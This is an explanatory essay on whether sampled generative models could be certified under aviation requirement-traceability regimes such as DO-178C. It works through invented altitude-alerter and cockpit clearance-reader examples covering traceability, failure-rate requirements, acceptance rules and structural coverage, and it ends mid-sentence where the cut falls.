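# Can stochastic generative systems be certified under requirement-traceability regimes?

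## What certification by traced requirements asks, and how a sampled model works

In safety certification, a regulator decides whether a product is safe enough for the use its maker proposes. Makers of software for civil aircraft usually show this by following DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011 jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which issues the same text as ED-12C. DO-178C is the most explicit example of a requirement-traceability regime. Under such a regime, the maker must link each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it, and link each piece of code back to a requirement.

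A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gets its behaviour from training rather than from written requirements. Training uses data to set the model's internal numbers. When the model runs, it computes a probability distribution over possible outputs and draws one. A *sampled model* is any generative model that works this way, so the same input can yield different outputs. Whether such a model could pass through DO-178C or a similar regime depends on the purpose of each piece of evidence the regime requires.

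### One requirement, from aircraft to test result

An altitude alerter, an ordinary aircraft function, can serve as a made-up example. The aircraft maker's engineers write a system requirement that the aircraft shall alert the crew when it departs from the selected altitude by more than 300 feet. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do but not how. One requires the software to set the alert within one second when measured and selected altitude differ by more than 300 feet. Another requires it to show a failure flag when the altitude measurement is invalid.

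Reviewers check the high-level requirements against the system requirement before anyone relies on them. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning implicit in DO-178C, explains that software can satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function if those requirements refine the system requirement badly.

Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. For example, every 100 milliseconds the alerter must set the alert to true if the altitude is valid and the difference exceeds 300 feet, and to false otherwise. The designers may also decide to average the last three readings, so that one noisy value does not set off the alert. No higher-level requirement calls for averaging, so this is a derived requirement. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in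 Product Certification* (2024), a memorandum from the European Union's aviation regulator, defines a derived requirement as one that introduces "behaviors or characteristics beyond those specified in higher-level requirements". The team must send it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, who ask whether averaging could delay an alert that matters.

Then comes the source code:

```
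if (altitude_valid && fabs(avg_altitude - selected_altitude) > 300.0)
    alert = true;
else
    alert = false;
```

A compiler translates this into executable object code, which runs on the aircraft and which the tests must exercise. Testers write their cases from the requirements. For example, the alerter should stay silent at a difference of 299 feet and sound within a second at 301 feet. Robustness cases give it inputs it should never receive, such as an altitude of minus 50,000 feet. Some tests must run on the target computer, because code that works on a desktop machine may not work on the aircraft's.

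Reviewers using the checklist *P10.STM Sample* (2023) look for two-way trace links between high-level and low-level requirements, between low-level requirements and source code, between requirements and test cases, between test cases and test procedures, and between test procedures and results. Tracing high-level requirements to the system requirement is also an objective, even for low-criticality software.

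Reading the trace downward finds missing functions, such as the failure flag if it has a high-level requirement but no low-level one. Reading upward finds what NASA's software engineering handbook calls extra functionality, which is source code with no parent in the design. Suppose the programmer added a line that silences the alert in a maintenance mode, for convenience on the test bench, and forgot about it. That line causes unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour of the delivered system that no requirement specifies, even though the programmer intended it.

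A reviewer can overlook such a line or link it to the wrong requirement. Structural coverage analysis gives the team a second chance to catch it by measuring how much of the program's structure the requirements-based tests exercise. Testers run those tests on a copy of the code that records which parts execute. Every test of the alerter passes, but the record shows that one line never ran, because no requirement mentions maintenance mode and so no test switches it on. The team must then explain the gap. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may need to be removed.

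### Assurance levels, and the failure rate that software does not get

How much of this a developer must do depends on the assurance level, which is the rigour demanded of a component according to the harm its failure could cause. A system safety assessment outside DO-178C sets the level. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, stresses that failure includes doing the wrong thing, which is often more serious than stopping. The table below uses the rates he reports for failure conditions and the counts of objectives from Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an earlier paper from the same NASA project. Some other counts give 62 objectives for level C.

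| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate of the failure condition, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 63 |
| D | Minor | none given | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | none | 0 |

The objectives grow from level D to level A. Level D requires tests against high-level requirements only. Level C adds tests against low-level requirements and requires every statement to run at least once (statement coverage). At level B, the tests must also take every decision in the code both ways, and someone other than the developer must carry out more of the checks. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. Level A also requires separate verification of any compiler-generated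 object code that no source statement accounts for, according to *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from the testing-tool maker LDRA.

Rushby sets out the derivation of the 10⁻⁹ figure. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and the aim is for none of these hundred conditions to occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can occur at a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

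DO-178C does not require developers to show that their software meets this number. For a mechanical part with a known failure rate, engineers can calculate the chance that the system fails. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that there is no agreed way to do this for design errors, so the industry uses design assurance, a set of activities meant to find and remove them. Completing all 71 objectives qualifies software for level A but does not produce a failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the safety rules set tolerable failure rates, while the objectives concern correctness and the higher levels just add more objectives. One resolution, which he favours, is that more evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs.

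Holloway's classification of the objectives fits this picture fairly well. In his first version, only 21 of the 71 level A objectives directly concern whether the software is correct. Another 36 concern how much confidence the evidence justifies, and 14 supply context. Coverage belongs in the confidence group, because software whose tests missed a statement may still be correct, but there is less reason to believe it is. In the later NASA study, every objective that separates level A from level B concerned confidence.

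All of this rests on an assumption that Holloway had to infer from the text of DO-178C. The standard treats justified confidence in the software's correctness as enough to show that the software does not contribute to unsafe conditions, provided that safety work outside the document has produced the right requirements. That condition was not met in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when the flight-control software pushed the nose down on the reading of one faulty sensor, as its requirements allowed.

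The regime also allows other methods. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the circular that recognises DO-178C, presents it as an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". A means of compliance is a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a rule. Applicants who choose DO-178C must satisfy every objective for their level, though they may propose different activities for doing so. Those who want to replace an objective must show that their substitute serves its intent, which Rushby considers difficult because nobody has written down the intent of most objectives. Holloway and Graydon found the same problem. At many steps in their reconstruction, they found no stated reason why the listed objectives should suffice, and they left the reasoning trivial. Anyone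 who proposes new evidence for a new kind of software must therefore first argue what the old evidence was meant to show.

Regulators approve aircraft software as part of a complete aircraft or engine, not as a standalone algorithm. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies the general safety rule to equipment "as installed on the airplane". Equipment can hold its own authorisation, but installing it raises further questions, for which EASA's memorandum gives separate guidance. Under this system, asking whether a given language model is certifiable makes sense only once someone has named the function, the aircraft and the level.

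### How a sampled model produces an answer

From here on, the example function is an invented cockpit language model called the clearance reader. A controller says over the radio, "Northair 214, descend flight level two four zero, heading one eight zero, speed two five zero, contact one three two decimal six." The clearance reader takes the audio and writes five fields: call sign, cleared level, heading, speed and radio frequency. The pilot compares them with what she heard and confirms or rejects them, and only confirmed values go on to the aircraft's other systems.

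The reader's assurance level would depend on the safety assessment. It would be level C if the assessors class a wrong flight level that the pilot misses as a major failure condition, and level D if they give the pilot's check enough weight to class the effect as minor.

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, a fragment or a number. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and whatever it has written so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token, appends it and repeats the whole step, until it draws a token that marks the end. With *z*ᵢ for the score of token *i* and *T* for a setting called the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

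*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose that the reader has written "cleared level: FL" and that only three tokens are in play.

| Next token | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 | 3 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| 340 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out. To draw a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, takes a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it. At *T* = 1, anything below 0.844 gives 240, anything from there to 0.958 gives 250, and the rest gives 340. If the number is 0.91, the reader writes 250, which is wrong. The same number gives the correct 240 at *T* = 0.5, and at *T* = 2 it gives 340, which is ten thousand feet too high. At a temperature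 of zero the formula divides by zero, so by convention the program takes the token with the highest score.

The random number comes from an algorithm that produces an irregular-looking sequence from a starting value, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. The variation is therefore a design choice, and an engineer can remove it by fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero, as long as the scores also come out identical each time, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. The answer can still be wrong without the variation. If 250 scores highest when the controller said 240, a temperature of zero gives 250 every time.

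Small chances of error add up over an answer. If the reader needs twenty tokens and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 at each step, it gets all twenty right about 82 percent of the time. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so at any positive temperature a wrong flight level will eventually appear unless engineers cut off the unlikely tokens or block the bad output afterwards. This conflicts with Rushby's idea of software that may be perfect, because a model that samples freely has zero probability of perfection from the start.

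### Learned, open-ended, sampled

Objections to certifying language models often run three separate difficulties together: the model is learned, its output is open-ended, and its output is sampled.

An ordinary neural network shares only one of a sampled model's difficulties, which is that its behaviour is learned. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, an aircraft-industry paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the problems this causes. The intended behaviour emerges from training rather than from written requirements, the network's weights are ill-suited to trace links, and one test case can reach 100 percent structural coverage because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. None of these problems involves chance. The paper calls the outputs of machine-learning systems "neither random nor unpredictable". The outputs are indeed not random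 if a network has fixed weights and returns its result directly, since the same input gives the same numbers. Their predictability is more open to question, because the paper also lists behaviour on unfamiliar inputs among the open problems.

Open-endedness makes it harder to decide what to compare an output with. A network that recommends a cruising level returns one number, which a tester can compare with a reference value. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens, and for many tasks, many of those strings would be acceptable answers to the same input. The tester then needs an acceptance rule, a stated procedure that decides whether an output passes or fails a requirement. The rule is fairly easy to state for the clearance reader, because each field must match what the controller said. The five fields were chosen partly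 for that reason; the rule would be much harder to state for a reader that summarised the clearance in its own words. Even with these fields specified, nothing in the generation process stops the model from writing a sixth field or a heading of 400 degrees.

A sampled model can pass a test once and fail it when the same input is repeated. If the tester plays the recording once at *T* = 1, the model gives the cleared level as 240 with a probability of 0.844, so the tester will probably record a pass. Over ten runs, the chance that every run gives 240 is about 18 percent.

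Each difficulty can occur without the others:

| System | Learned | Open-ended | Sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude alerter | no | no | no |
| Network that recommends a cruising level | yes | no | no |
| Compiler | no | yes | no |
| Radio that waits a random time before it retransmits | no | no | yes |
| Clearance reader, temperature zero | yes | partly | no |
| Clearance reader, temperature one | yes | partly | yes |

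The two bottom rows differ only in the column that an engineer can change with a setting. The trouble with trace links and coverage comes from the property recorded in the "learned" column, and it is fully present in the cruising-level network, which never draws a random number.

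## Writing requirements for generated output and tracing them to a model

The trace links for the clearance reader start out like those for the altitude alerter. Under a system requirement, the reader shall show the crew the values the controller spoke, and high-level requirements cover the five fields. The reader also has source code, perhaps a few thousand lines that multiply matrices, apply softmax and draw tokens. These lines all trace to one requirement, "compute this network and draw from its distribution", and a reviewer can check the link in the ordinary way. But the same lines would also run a model that wrote recipes. The program reads clearances because of its weights, the numbers set in training. There may be a billion of them, and their values aren't specified in any requirement.

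Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that the traceability objectives of DO-178C are "not achievable for an ML model" because nobody can map automatically tuned values to particular functions. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, find an earlier cause in the functions that people give to networks. If engineers could break "recognise the spoken flight level" into low-level requirements, they could program the function by hand and would have little reason to train a network.

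That argument fits the clearance reader well, because nobody has written down rules for recognizing "two four zero" over a noisy radio in many accents. It fits the cruising-level network less well. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe that network as a compact replacement for a conventional algorithm that needed too much computation, so its developers can compare it with that algorithm.

Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way around the gap for software of low criticality. The network is trained before the software process begins, and the software team receives it as a design detailed enough to code from directly. The network then counts as the low-level requirements. Source code traces to it easily, and the missing trace is now between the network and the high-level requirements. Level D doesn't require that trace, because the objectives for low-level requirements start at level C. If the safety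 assessors place the clearance reader at level D, the missing trace doesn't count against the applicant, but the same reader fails the objectives at level C.

### Weights as parameter data

Model weights seem to fit DO-178C's category of parameter data items, which are files, such as configuration tables, that change how software behaves without changing its executable code. The alerter's 300-foot threshold could be stored in one. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that training likewise changes values in memory without changing the code.

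The Forum for Aeronautical Software's topic paper *FTP1034* (2022) distinguishes two objectives that apply to such files. The first requires the file to be correct and complete. It must have the structure that the high-level requirements define and contain nothing they do not define, and each element must have the correct value and be consistent with the others. The second requires verification to cover every element, which the Forum compares to structural coverage of code.

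A weights file passes the check on structure. The design gives the number of layers and their sizes, and a short program can confirm that the file matches them and contains nothing else. The check on values doesn't work. The correct value for the alerter's threshold is 300 because a requirement gives it, but no requirement could specify the forty-eight-millionth weight of the clearance reader. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, moves thousands of weights without changing the function the network computes, so a single weight has no correct value on its own. Only the whole set can be right or wrong, and the evidence for whether it is right is how the reader performs in tests.

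One could read "correct" more weakly, to mean that the file on the aircraft matches the file that training produced. A checksum can verify this and is worth running, but it only checks the copying, so a bad model would pass if it were copied accurately.

Coverage is no more helpful. The Forum suggests that an applicant might link each element of the file to the test cases that verify it. The threshold would link to the cases at 299 and 301 feet. But in an ordinary dense network, every recording passes through practically every weight, so practically every weight would link to every test, and the links would not show what any particular weight does.

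Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the parameter-data route on related grounds. The applicant would have to verify all the behaviour produced by the file's contents, which is practical for a small table but, in their judgement, impossible for a large model. Their choice of label also matters at level D, where the objective on correct values applies but the objectives on low-level requirements do not. A network can pass at that level if it counts as a design, but would probably fail if it counted as parameter data. A regulator might fairly ask for a reason for the choice, because a weights file closely fits the definition of parameter data.

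### Tracing through data and training runs

The proposed substitute is *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the trained model meets its requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl give perhaps the clearest argument that it replaces the missing layer. Low-level requirements contain everything a programmer needs to write the code. Training requires the training data, the network's architecture and what they call the learning configuration, which includes the measure of error, the training settings, the random seeds and the software versions. Together these determine the weights, so they can replace the low-level requirements.

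Like the low-level requirements it replaces, the new layer is sufficient to produce the software, but a reviewer can't read it and see what the software will do. The requirement "set the alert to true if the difference exceeds 300 feet" lets a reviewer predict the software's behavior, while listening to 200,000 recordings shows only what the model was trained on.

A 2024 EASA concept paper on machine learning arranges the activities in a W. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements refined down to code on the left and tests going back up on the right. EASA adds a second V inside it for data and training. The W first appeared in a 2020 EASA research project, and the draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 also uses it. The table below shows roughly what the steps would be for the clearance reader. The *operational design domain* (ODD) in the first row is the declared set of conditions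 and inputs for which the maker intends the system.

| Step | What the team does | What it can then trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements for the learned component | Writes requirements for the five fields; declares an ODD of radio noise, accents, speaking rates and phraseology | Requirements to the system requirement |
| Data management | Collects and labels recordings; splits them into training, validation and test sets | Each set to its source recordings |
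| Learning process management | Chooses the architecture, training method and settings | Choices to requirements |
| Model training | Runs the training and keeps its records | Weights to one version of the data and settings |
| Learning process verification | Runs the trained model on the test set | Results to requirements |
| Model implementation | Freezes the weights and converts the model for the aircraft's computer | Converted model to trained model |
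| Inference model verification and integration | Repeats the tests on that computer | Results to requirements |
| Independent data and learning verification | Rechecks that the data cover the ODD and the tests cover the requirements | Test set to ODD |
| Requirements verification | Tests the reader as part of the whole system | Results to the requirements in the first row |

Some of the existing process still applies. If the team discards every recording that its transcribers found too noisy to label, that rule is a derived requirement, like the alerter's averaging, and EASA wants the safety assessors to see it too. They might well object, since a pilot would most want help when the channel is noisy.

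The link from requirements to data is weaker than it appears in the table. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a requirement that a function shall recognise obstacles in an urban setting. Every picture in the data set is urban, so every picture traces to the requirement, but the trace does not justify including any particular picture. They propose an intermediate document, the domain coverage model, which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. For the clearance reader, the parts might include two similar call signs on one frequency, or a controller who says "two four zero, correction, two five zero". Each recording traces to a part, and each part to a requirement. This makes a part with no recordings easy to spot, like a requirement with no code in a conventional project.

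Other proposals have the same general form. The aviation company Xwing's *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) proposes tracking requirements, data, software, training and test results together, and says this is no "magic recipe". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes ED-324 as a move from tracing code to tracing the lineage of data and models.

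All of this assumes that the developer trained the model. A real clearance reader would more likely start from a language model another company trained on a large part of the public internet. For bought-in models, EASA lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documentation for most of the training objectives and assemble only a test set. If the applicant trains the model further on clearances, the data objectives apply in full to the new recordings, which may account for very little of what the model has learned. Suppliers often keep the original data secret. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, add that the original data are too large to assess even when the supplier makes them available.

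EASA also wants the applicant to analyse the unused functions of a purchased model and deactivate them. In a conventional library, a programmer can remove the routines that nothing calls. But a language model used to read clearances may also be able to translate Portuguese with the same weights. An engineer can restrict what the model may output, but there is no separate translation routine to remove. EASA did not write the 2024 paper with such models in mind, and left generative language models to later issues.

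### What the new trace can still find

Configuration control still applies in full. EASA wants the data sets, and the tools that transformed them, under the same version control as the model, and every operation on the data has to be reproducible. If the reader misrecognizes "tree", the radio pronunciation of "three", an investigator can establish which recordings went into that version and whether any contained the word. Aravantinos and Diehl note that teams easily lose track of which data produced which weights, so this improves on common practice.

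Checking that the tests are complete is also still possible, because it never depended on the code. Each requirement must have test cases, and EASA adds that the evaluation should cover all pairs of ODD parameters, such as heavy noise together with fast speech. The search for missing functions still works in part. A part of the domain with no recordings is a warning sign, but the model may have failed to learn even a part with a thousand recordings, and only testing can show whether it did.

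Tracing can miss unintended behaviour in a model. A reviewer could notice that the alerter's forgotten maintenance-mode line had no parent requirement. But suppose most of the Northair flights in the reader's training data came from one control centre, which usually cleared them to flight level 240. The model learns to favour 240 when it detects "Northair" through static. No single line of code contains this bias, and every recording traces to a proper requirement, so a reviewer would find no item without a parent. If the test recordings came from the same centre, the bias may even raise the test score.

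EASA looks for such behaviour by other means, chiefly by testing how the model responds to disturbed and unusual inputs across the ODD, along with methods for explaining its outputs. These can work, but a test reveals unwanted behaviour only if some input triggers it, whereas a reviewer tracing code to requirements can find an orphan line without running it.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a specialist at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes another approach, in which researchers used the verification tool Marabou to analyse a neural network for collision avoidance. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The method checks a stated property mathematically, so someone has to think of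 the property first. Cofer expects such arguments to work for small networks with a few numerical inputs, and says that complex networks cannot yet meet the objectives. He also calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to learned models, which is a stronger claim than the evidence on configuration and tests supports.

### Three ways to write the requirement

If the trace runs from requirements to test results, with the weights as a sealed box in between, the wording of the requirement has to bear more of the load. The clearance reader's requirement for the flight level could take the traditional form:

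> For every clearance within the ODD, the reader shall write the flight level that the controller assigned.

A single error violates a requirement that every output be correct. At any positive temperature, without further limits on the output, the model fails this requirement before testing starts. At temperature zero the model could meet it, but nobody expects it to. Aravantinos and Diehl remark that developers of such functions can't expect to pass all their tests. In a DO-178C project, each failure would leave an open problem.

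The requirement can instead set a limit:

> Over clearances drawn from the ODD, the probability that the reader writes a wrong flight level shall be at most 1 in 10,000.

This is a requirement that a sampled model might meet, but it has more parts than it seems to. "Drawn from the ODD" needs a distribution that states how often each kind of clearance occurs. Write *D*(*x*) for the probability of input *x*, and *q*(*x*) for the probability that one run on *x* gives a wrong level. The failure probability is then

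*P* = Σₓ *D*(*x*) *q*(*x*)

With reproducible scores and temperature zero, *q*(*x*) is 0 or 1 for each input, and the only randomness is in which clearance comes next. With sampling, *q*(*x*) can also take any value between 0 and 1. Two readers can therefore have the same *P* = 1/10,000 but different patterns of failure. One always fails on one clearance in 10,000 and never on the rest, while the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given clearance. Running the model a second time on the same clearance exposes many of the second reader's errors and none of the first's.

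An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. If controllers with a certain accent give 1 percent of clearances, and the reader gets 1 percent of theirs wrong but makes no other errors, it just meets the overall limit. Its error rate for that group is still a hundred times the limit. A careful requirement would therefore also set limits for parts of the ODD.

The limit has to come from the safety assessment. Suppose a flight receives ten clearances an hour and the pilot misses one wrong level in a hundred. A limit of 1 wrong level in 10,000 clearances then gives 10 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ undetected errors per hour, the tolerable rate for a major failure condition. The pilot's miss rate must be the rate for cases where the reader is wrong, because static that causes the reader's error may also mislead the pilot, and a plausible wrong level on the screen may persuade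 her that she heard it.

Putting a failure rate on software departs from DO-178C, but regulators have begun to move in this direction for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration expects applicants to write requirements on quantities such as a model's expected error and the statistical confidence in its output. Demonstrating the limit with 95 percent confidence is laborious, since it takes about 30,000 clearances without an error, but evidence can support such a requirement.

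A third form drops correctness and states a rule for each output:

> The reader shall display a clearance only if it has exactly the five fields and each value is within its field's allowed range.

A small conventional program can enforce this rule on every output, and each line of that program can be traced to its requirement. The program would block a sixth field or a heading of 400 degrees, but it wouldn't catch flight level 250 when the controller said 240. A specification for the reader would probably need both the limit and the rule, because the rule always holds but covers only errors that are visible in the output itself.

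### Deciding whether an output passes

The probabilistic form depends on counting failures, which requires an acceptance rule. For the flight level, the rule can be a comparison with a transcript, once the team has agreed to treat "FL240" and "flight level 240" as the same and to use the corrected level when a clearance is corrected. But if transcribers write down the wrong level in one recording in a thousand, the comparison will wrongly fail about 0.1 percent of correct outputs, ten times the limit the team wants to test.

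The difficulty grows with open-ended output. If the reader summarised each clearance in its own words, measures that count words shared with a reference summary would give "descend to flight level 250" nearly full marks when the correct level was 240. Developers therefore often use a second language model as a judge. Bena and colleagues warn that such judges are unreliable, and that wording and the order of the alternatives can change their verdicts. They add that a language model used to assess another must itself be assessed.

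If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can correct for it. Let *t* be the true failure rate. The judge flags a share *d* of the bad outputs (its detection rate) and a share *f* of the good ones (its false-alarm rate). The overall flagged rate *r* is

*r* = *t* *d* + (1 − *t*) *f*

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If a judge flags 1.5 percent of all outputs, and it flags 90 percent of bad outputs and 1 percent of good ones, the true failure rate is (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.56 percent. Of 10,000 outputs, about 56 are bad. The judge flags about 51 of those and about 99 good ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false. The 1.5 percent flag rate is nearly three times the true failure rate.

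The correction works tolerably well at that level, but the same judge cannot test a limit of 1 in 10,000. The flagged rate would be 1.0000 percent for a perfect reader and 1.0089 percent for a reader exactly at the limit. To tell them apart, the team must know the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. If it estimates that rate by having people check 10,000 good outputs, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage point, and an error of that size shifts the corrected failure rate by about eleven times the limit. Reducing the standard error to half the gap between the two readers would take about five million checked outputs. A team that could check that many would not need the judge, because 30,000 checked outputs without a fault would be enough to show that the reader meets the limit.

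The error rates also apply only to the combination of judge, reader and inputs used to measure them. A new version of the reader may make subtler mistakes, and a judge built on the same model as the reader may misinterpret the same inputs.

Having people recheck every flagged output works better. If they judge correctly, this removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures. With a detection rate of 90 percent, the team needs about a ninth more outputs to make up for those misses. But the team still has to establish that rate, which is difficult because real failures are assumed to be rare. It could use planted errors, which are easier to obtain but may also be easier to detect.

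### The Milan scheme

Bena and colleagues have built acceptance rules into a full certification scheme for applications that use language models, covering properties such as robustness, security and readability. They assume that nobody can specify a single correct behaviour for such an application in advance, so a certification authority instead lists several behaviours, each compatible with the property being certified.

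The list takes the form of a graph. Each node is a verification step that specifies what to examine and how, and the evidence found determines the next step. In one example, the application writes configuration files for a cloud service, and the prompt requires high availability. If the file sets up several copies of the service without balancing the load, the next step checks how traffic reaches them. If it sets up a load balancer that adds and removes copies, the next step checks for a minimum and maximum number. The steps fall into four groups, covering the original training, the adaptation to the task, the model's responses and the finished product. The graph is strictly a hypergraph, in which one link can join several steps, so the process can require all of them before moving on. The authority issues a certificate if at least one complete path through the graph has the required evidence,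 and the certificate includes the graph.

This restores part of what tracing provides. A reader of the certificate can follow a property to the behaviours that count as having it and then to the evidence, but not to the model's weights. Where the supplier keeps the original training secret, the scheme omits that group of steps or relies on documentation. The authority must also write out the compatible behaviours by hand, which Bena and colleagues acknowledge is a heavy burden.

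Their experiments show how much the result depends on the acceptance rule. One experiment tested whether models wrote secure deployment files. The team submitted each prompt ten times and accepted the result if at least one file contained three mandatory protections. CodeLlama passed at two of the four levels of prompt detail, with four secure files out of ten at one level and one out of ten at the other. Qwen3-Coder, a newer model, produced secure files every time. Under this rule, a model that succeeds once in ten runs passes just as one that always succeeds does.

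Such a rule would be useless for the clearance reader. At *T* = 1 the reader writes the correct level with a probability of 0.844, so the chance that at least one of five runs is correct is 1 − 0.156⁵, or about 99.99 percent. But the pilot sees only one run, and gets a wrong level about one time in six. Accepting the best of several outputs makes sense only if the working system also generates several and can pick out the correct one. A program can pick out a correct configuration file by looking for the three protections, but it can't pick out the correct flight level, because in flight there is no transcript to compare with.

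## Structural coverage in code and in neural networks

A team can use an acceptance rule to decide whether one test passed, but not whether it has tested enough. For ordinary aircraft software, teams judge that largely by structural coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for DO-178C's predecessor, explains that the industry relies on coverage because engineers could not calculate a failure rate or test every input, and needed some other sign that their testing was complete.

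### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Statement coverage, the weakest of the three measures, requires every statement to run at least once. Suppose the alerter's code sets the alert to false and then, inside an `if`, sets it to true when the altitude is valid and the difference exceeds 300 feet. One test with a valid altitude and a difference of 301 feet executes every statement, but it doesn't check that the alerter ever stays silent. Decision coverage fills this gap by requiring tests that make the whole expression in the `if`, called the decision, both true and false.

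MC/DC also looks at the conditions, the separate true-or-false parts of a decision. Give the alerter a test button. It should now sound when the altitude is valid (A) and the difference exceeds 300 feet (B), or when the crew is pressing the button (C). The decision is "(A and B) or C", and four tests are enough:

| Test | A: altitude valid | B: over 300 feet | C: button pressed | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
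| TTF | true | true | false | sounds |
| FTF | false | true | false | silent |
| TFF | true | false | false | silent |
| TFT | true | false | true | sounds |

Each condition needs a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes too. The pairs are TTF and FTF for A, TTF and TFF for B, and TFF and TFT for C. Decision coverage would have accepted just TTF and FTF, and code that checked only A would have passed both. A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, those numbers are 11 and 1,024.

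Full MC/DC does not prove that the decision is correct. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", so that the button works only while the altitude is valid. The four tests give the same results and still show the independent effect of each condition. A tester working from the requirement "the alert shall sound whenever the crew presses the button" might well test the button with an invalid altitude, and that test would fail.

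This is one reason the order of work matters. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a kind of test. The team first checks that every requirement has tests, and only then looks at which code those tests executed. Engineers at the verification company Verocel rerun the same low-level requirements-based tests with coverage measurement switched on, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. An executed line counts only if someone has compared the resulting behaviour with the requirement the line traces to.

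NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on coverage, lists four explanations for a coverage gap: a missing requirement, a missing test, extraneous code, and deactivated code, which the maker keeps for some other configuration. The alerter's forgotten maintenance-mode line is extraneous unless the maker decides that the test bench needs it. In that case it is deactivated code, and the maker has to document it and keep it from running in flight.

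Testing against requirements alone would not reveal such gaps, because requirements leave the programmer free to choose how to structure the code. Hayhurst and colleagues describe software that monitors a stop light. One programmer may write that red is on when the red lamp is lit, and another that red is on when neither green nor yellow is. The two versions agree until the power fails and all three lamps go dark. A tester who knows only the requirement can't tell which version the programmer wrote, but structural coverage is measured on the code itself.

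### One recording covers the whole program

The clearance reader's program consists mostly of loops like this one, simplified here to a single layer of a plain network:

```
for each neuron j in the layer:
    sum = bias[j]
    for each input i:
        sum = sum + weight[j][i] * value[i]
    if (sum > 0) out[j] = sum;
    else         out[j] = 0;
```

One recording sends thousands of sums through that `if`, some positive and some negative, so the decision goes both ways. Because the decision has only one condition, this also satisfies MC/DC. In the code that draws tokens, the check for the end-of-answer token is likewise false many times and then true once. Apart from code that handles faults, such as missing audio, a single clearance can give 100 percent coverage by all three measures, including MC/DC, which DO-178C requires only for level A.

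The coverage record would show no gap, whatever was wrong. Coverage would be complete even if the team forgot to test clearances that the controller corrects halfway through. If nobody wrote a requirement for levels given in metres, the model would still process them, using the same lines of code. The learned preference for flight level 240 on Northair flights is stored in weights that the program multiplies for every airline. Cofer argues more generally that full coverage of a neural network is too easy to reach and cannot reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

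So the reader passes this part of the regime. At level C, where only statement coverage applies, it could meet the objective with its first test. But meeting it gives an assessor almost none of the assurance the objective is meant to provide, and this is due to learning alone.

In a network built only from neurons like those above, each pattern of positive and zero outputs gives a different linear formula from input to output. A thousand neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰¹. Processing one recording runs every line of the program but produces only one of these patterns, so researchers looked for a way to measure coverage inside the network.

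### Counting neurons instead of lines

Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed the simplest such measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). Write *a*(*x*) for the value that a neuron produces on test input *x*, its activation. For a threshold *t*,

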